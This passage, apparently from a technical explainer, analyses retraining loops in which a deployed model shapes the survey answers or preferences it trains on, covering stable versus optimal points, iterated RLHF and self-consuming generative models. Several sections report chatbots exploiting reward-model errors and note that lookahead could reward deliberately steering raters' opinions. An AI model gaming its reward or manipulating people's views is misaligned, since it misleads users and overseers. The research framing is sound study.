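The curvature of the loss matters because a flat loss lets a small change in the answers cause a large change in the model. Without curvature, retraining can fail to settle however weakly the model influences people's answers. Suppose an app shows only the topic that led the latest survey, viewers are evenly split between sport and music, and showing either topic for a week lowers its support by one point. The app will alternate between sport and music forever. Retraining can also fail to settle when people's answers change suddenly in response to the model. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, people's answers are 1 while the model's setting is below one half and 0 once it reaches one half,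 so no stable setting exists.

The evidence here is a mathematical argument and a simulation that combines real credit records with an invented formula for how applicants respond. The framework assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same survey answers, no matter when the developer deploys it. It doesn't cover opinions that drift for other reasons, or people whose views still reflect an earlier version of the system.

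### Stable and best

A stable model fits the answers that it helps to produce, but another model might produce answers that it fits even better. The model with the lowest loss on its own data is *performatively optimal*. Formally, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ appears twice because changing the model also changes the data.

In the news example, 2 is both stable and optimal because the app then matches the average answer exactly. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that the stable and optimal points coincide for squared losses when a model shifts only the average, linearly and by less than one unit for each unit of change in the model. The two points differ if the model also changes how much people disagree.

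Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the app shows no news, and each news video per hour adds another 0.5, because some viewers become keen and others get fed up:

| News videos shown per hour | Average answer | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 (optimal) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

The stable setting has twice the error of the optimal one, and the gap widens quickly as the influence on the average grows. With a dependence of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the stable setting would have 26 times the error of the optimal one.

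"Optimal" refers only to prediction error. Showing half a news video per hour gives people less news than they ask for, and less than they would have asked for without the app. This rate has low prediction error because people who see little news agree with each other more.

The optimum can also lie further from people's original views than the stable point does. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same calculation applies to a yes–no survey. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would say yes without any influence, and each percentage point by which the model's prediction differs from 50% moves the group's yes share 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the actual figures. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, when the actual figures are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too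 extreme, but its squared error is lower because groups with more one-sided answers are easier to predict. Aiming for the performative optimum here would therefore reward the model for polarising the groups.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, can move the point where retraining settles. If the penalty is $\lambda\theta^2/2$, the news app's update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1 + 0.5\,\theta_t}{1+\lambda}$$

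With a penalty of $\lambda = 1.5$, the app shows 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496 videos per hour and settles at the optimal 0.5. Kabra and Patel give a formula for the right penalty, but it depends on how strongly the model affects the average and the spread, which a developer normally doesn't know. With a penalty of 0.5, the app would instead settle at 1, the uninfluenced answer. The developer still has to decide whether to aim for the optimal value or the uninfluenced one.

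When the survey covers a limited number of people, each week's sampling error also affects what the app shows and therefore the next week's answers. If 100 people answer each week with a standard deviation of 1, the setting keeps fluctuating by about 0.12 when the dependence is 0.5 and by 0.23 when it is 0.9, compared with 0.10 when there is no feedback. Kabra and Patel suggest surveying more people over time, or steadily increasing the penalty for changes from the previous setting. Their results are purely mathematical and cover squared losses and linear responses.

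### What retraining preserves

Even when a system's influence is strong, retraining may still learn something about what people would have wanted anyway. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average response to an item $x$ has two parts,

$$m(x) + b\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the deployed model's prediction and $m(x)$ is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, retraining settles at

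$$\frac{m(x)}{1+\delta-b}$$

whenever $b$ is smaller in size than $1+\delta$. A dependence of 1.5 would never settle without a penalty, but a penalty of 1 makes it settle. Every item's signal is multiplied by the same number, so the final ranking follows the stable signal even if that signal is weak.

In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Suppose two videos have quality 1 and 3, but the platform starts with predictions of 10 and 0. Repeated retraining eventually brings the predictions to 1 and 3, but the better video doesn't get the higher prediction until the 18th round.

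When a model's target comes from surveys, the stable signal includes everything in the answers that doesn't depend on the model. If every survey uses the same slanted wording, the wording's effect on the answers is part of that signal, and retraining will preserve it along with people's preferences.

The ranking result also requires the model to influence every item equally. Hardt shows that when it doesn't, and there is no penalty, the stable prediction for each item is $m(x)/(1-b(x))$. Suppose an informative video has a signal $m(x)$ of 3 and a dependence $b(x)$ of 0.2, while a sensational one has a signal of 1 and a dependence of 0.8. Their stable predictions are 3.75 and 5. Retraining ranks the sensational video first because showing it creates more demand for it, although no part of the system optimizes for that effect.

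In the simple model, a developer can recover the uninfluenced answer by watching how retraining moves. The news app's settings of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 give

$$b = \frac{1.75-1.5}{1.5-1} = 0.5, \qquad m = 1.5 - 0.5\times 1 = 1$$

This works only while the setting is still changing, because at 2 both differences are zero. It is also sensitive to small survey errors. If the second survey came out 0.05 too high and the third 0.05 too low, the estimates would be 0.32 and 1.23. Any outside event that changed people's interest in news between the surveys would also distort the estimates. Hardt's results are theoretical and mostly assume unlimited data.

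### Repeated training on human feedback

Chatbot developers often follow a similar loop, repeating RLHF with choices between the latest model's replies. The new comparisons should show which replies the old reward model overrated.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of preference collection and retraining with small language models. Each round used new preferences on 1,000 instructions, supplied by a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, hard optimisation eventually pushed the score given by the larger model below zero. After four rounds, scores for several versions of the procedure stayed above zero at the same distance from the starting model. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

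Retraining the reward model on the data from every round worked best, and restarting the chatbot from its original version each time was safest. Chatbots that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. The simulated rater's preferences were fixed, however, so the experiment shows what happens when a chatbot changes which replies people judge, but not when it also changes what they think of those replies.

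The conditions for convergence may not hold in this setting. The theorem needs a loss whose curvature stays above some positive constant, which neural networks don't have. Even the Bradley–Terry loss flattens as a choice becomes one-sided. Its curvature with respect to the score gap is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.01 when the model predicts 99%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss, so its curvature in that direction is zero. A tiny change in scores can also change which reply ranks first, so the data may change abruptly from one round to the next. These problems don't prove that retraining will fail. Hardt gets convergence for yes–no answers, whose loss flattens in the same way, by assuming unlimited data and an influence that adds linearly to the log-odds.

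*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how repeated retraining can make a reward model's errors worse. Changing a chatbot's replies affects both its score from the current reward model and the data developers use to train the next one. Standard training ignores the second effect. The chatbot can then exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting replies can reinforce those errors. In tests with small networks, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the rater wanted.

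Their remedy is a penalty that accounts for the effect on the next reward model. They report that it prevented the problem in simple simulations and with a language model of about a billion parameters. Looking ahead helps in their model because the rater's true opinion is fixed and the feedback reveals it. An overrated reply therefore loses its advantage after retraining, so a chatbot that looks ahead has less incentive to produce it. If the chatbot could change the rater's opinion, looking ahead could also reward the deliberate steering discussed in the previous section. Their proofs also assume that the reward-model loss is strongly curved.

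Restarting from the original model also helped in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. One version used direct preference optimisation to favour the latest model's replies over the original model's, representing users who always prefer newer replies. When training continued from the latest model, the trait often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original, the trait grew in only one configuration, and it stopped growing there after the second round. Growth was also rare when the researchers trained on generated documents without any preferences, occurring in 12 of 270 runs.

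Roe and colleagues assumed what users prefer rather than surveying them. Restarting the model may do less to reduce influence that passes through people. The news app already restarts every week, keeping only the latest survey average from its previous version, and its target still doubles.

### When preferences follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model how a generative model and its users' preferences influence each other over repeated rounds of training. In each round, the model generates several candidates and a user picks one, following a formula that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two candidates. The developer trains the next model on the chosen items, possibly mixed with a fixed set of outside data. The user's preferences then move a little towards what the new model produces.

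When all the training data come from users' choices, the model can end up producing only one kind of item, which can be any kind that starts with a large enough lead. Selection alone has much of this effect, even if nobody's preferences change. For example, if users prefer topic A to topic B 55% of the time and pick from a very large number of candidates each round, the odds of the model producing A rise by a factor of 1.22 per round. If the two topics start at 50% each, they will be at 98% and 2% after 20 rounds.

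Wei and colleagues' main experiment used an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat images came to dominate instead. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the original preference still had 82% of the weight at the end. The result is better evidence about repeated selection than about changing preferences. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but the formula and speed of the simulated drift are their own assumptions.

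With enough outside data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. When 90% of the training data came from a balanced set of real images, both groups of simulated users ended up with a roughly balanced mix. The proof guarantees a single end point only under much stricter conditions. Even if users choose almost at random, more than five sixths of the data must come from outside. With choices as sharp as those in the experiment, users' selections would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of the data. Wei and colleagues say these bounds are worst cases, and the experiment supports this.

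The balanced mix came from the outside data, since none of the simulated users had asked for it. Whoever selects those data largely decides what the system ends up producing. In another test, the researchers chose outside data to preserve four kinds of image. Each kind still made up at least 8% of the output after 20 rounds, although only a third of the training data came from outside.

### Adding uninfluenced answers

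A developer can steady a surveyed target in the same way, by mixing in answers from before deployment or from people who haven't used the system. If these make up a share $w$ of the training data, the news app settles at

$$\frac{m}{1-(1-w)\,b}$$

provided $(1-w)b$ is between −1 and 1. With an uninfluenced average of 1, the end points are:

| Share of uninfluenced answers | Dependence 0.5 | Dependence 1 | Dependence 1.5 |
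|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Never settles | Never settles |
| 25% | 1.6 | 4 | Never settles |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Half the answers are enough to stabilize the target, even with the strongest dependence in the table. But the stable target is still four times what people would have said without the app.

The share also has to stay constant. If the developer averages all past surveys, the early answers count for less and less. The news app would reach 1.65 after 10 surveys and 1.89 after 100, still approaching 2. Pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues, whose simulated rater had fixed preferences, but here it only slows the drift.

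In Hardt's model of language models that train on their own text, any constant share of human-written text eventually returns the system fully to the human distribution, and the size of the share affects only the speed. With 10% human text, about 12% of the original gap remains after 20 rounds. This holds because generated text returns to the training data unchanged. With surveys, the system influences some of the people who answer, so the share of uninfluenced answers affects both where the target settles and how quickly.

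If the app also influences non-users indirectly, with 0.3 times the effect it has on users, as in the earlier comparison-group example, even training only on non-users' answers would bring it to 1.18 instead of 1.

Answers from before deployment avoid this problem, but they miss later changes that the app didn't cause. Suppose an election raises the uninfluenced average from 1 to 3. With a dependence of 0.5 and half the data from before deployment, the app settles at 2.67, below the 3 that people would now want without its influence. If that half instead comes from new respondents the app hasn't influenced, it settles at 4.
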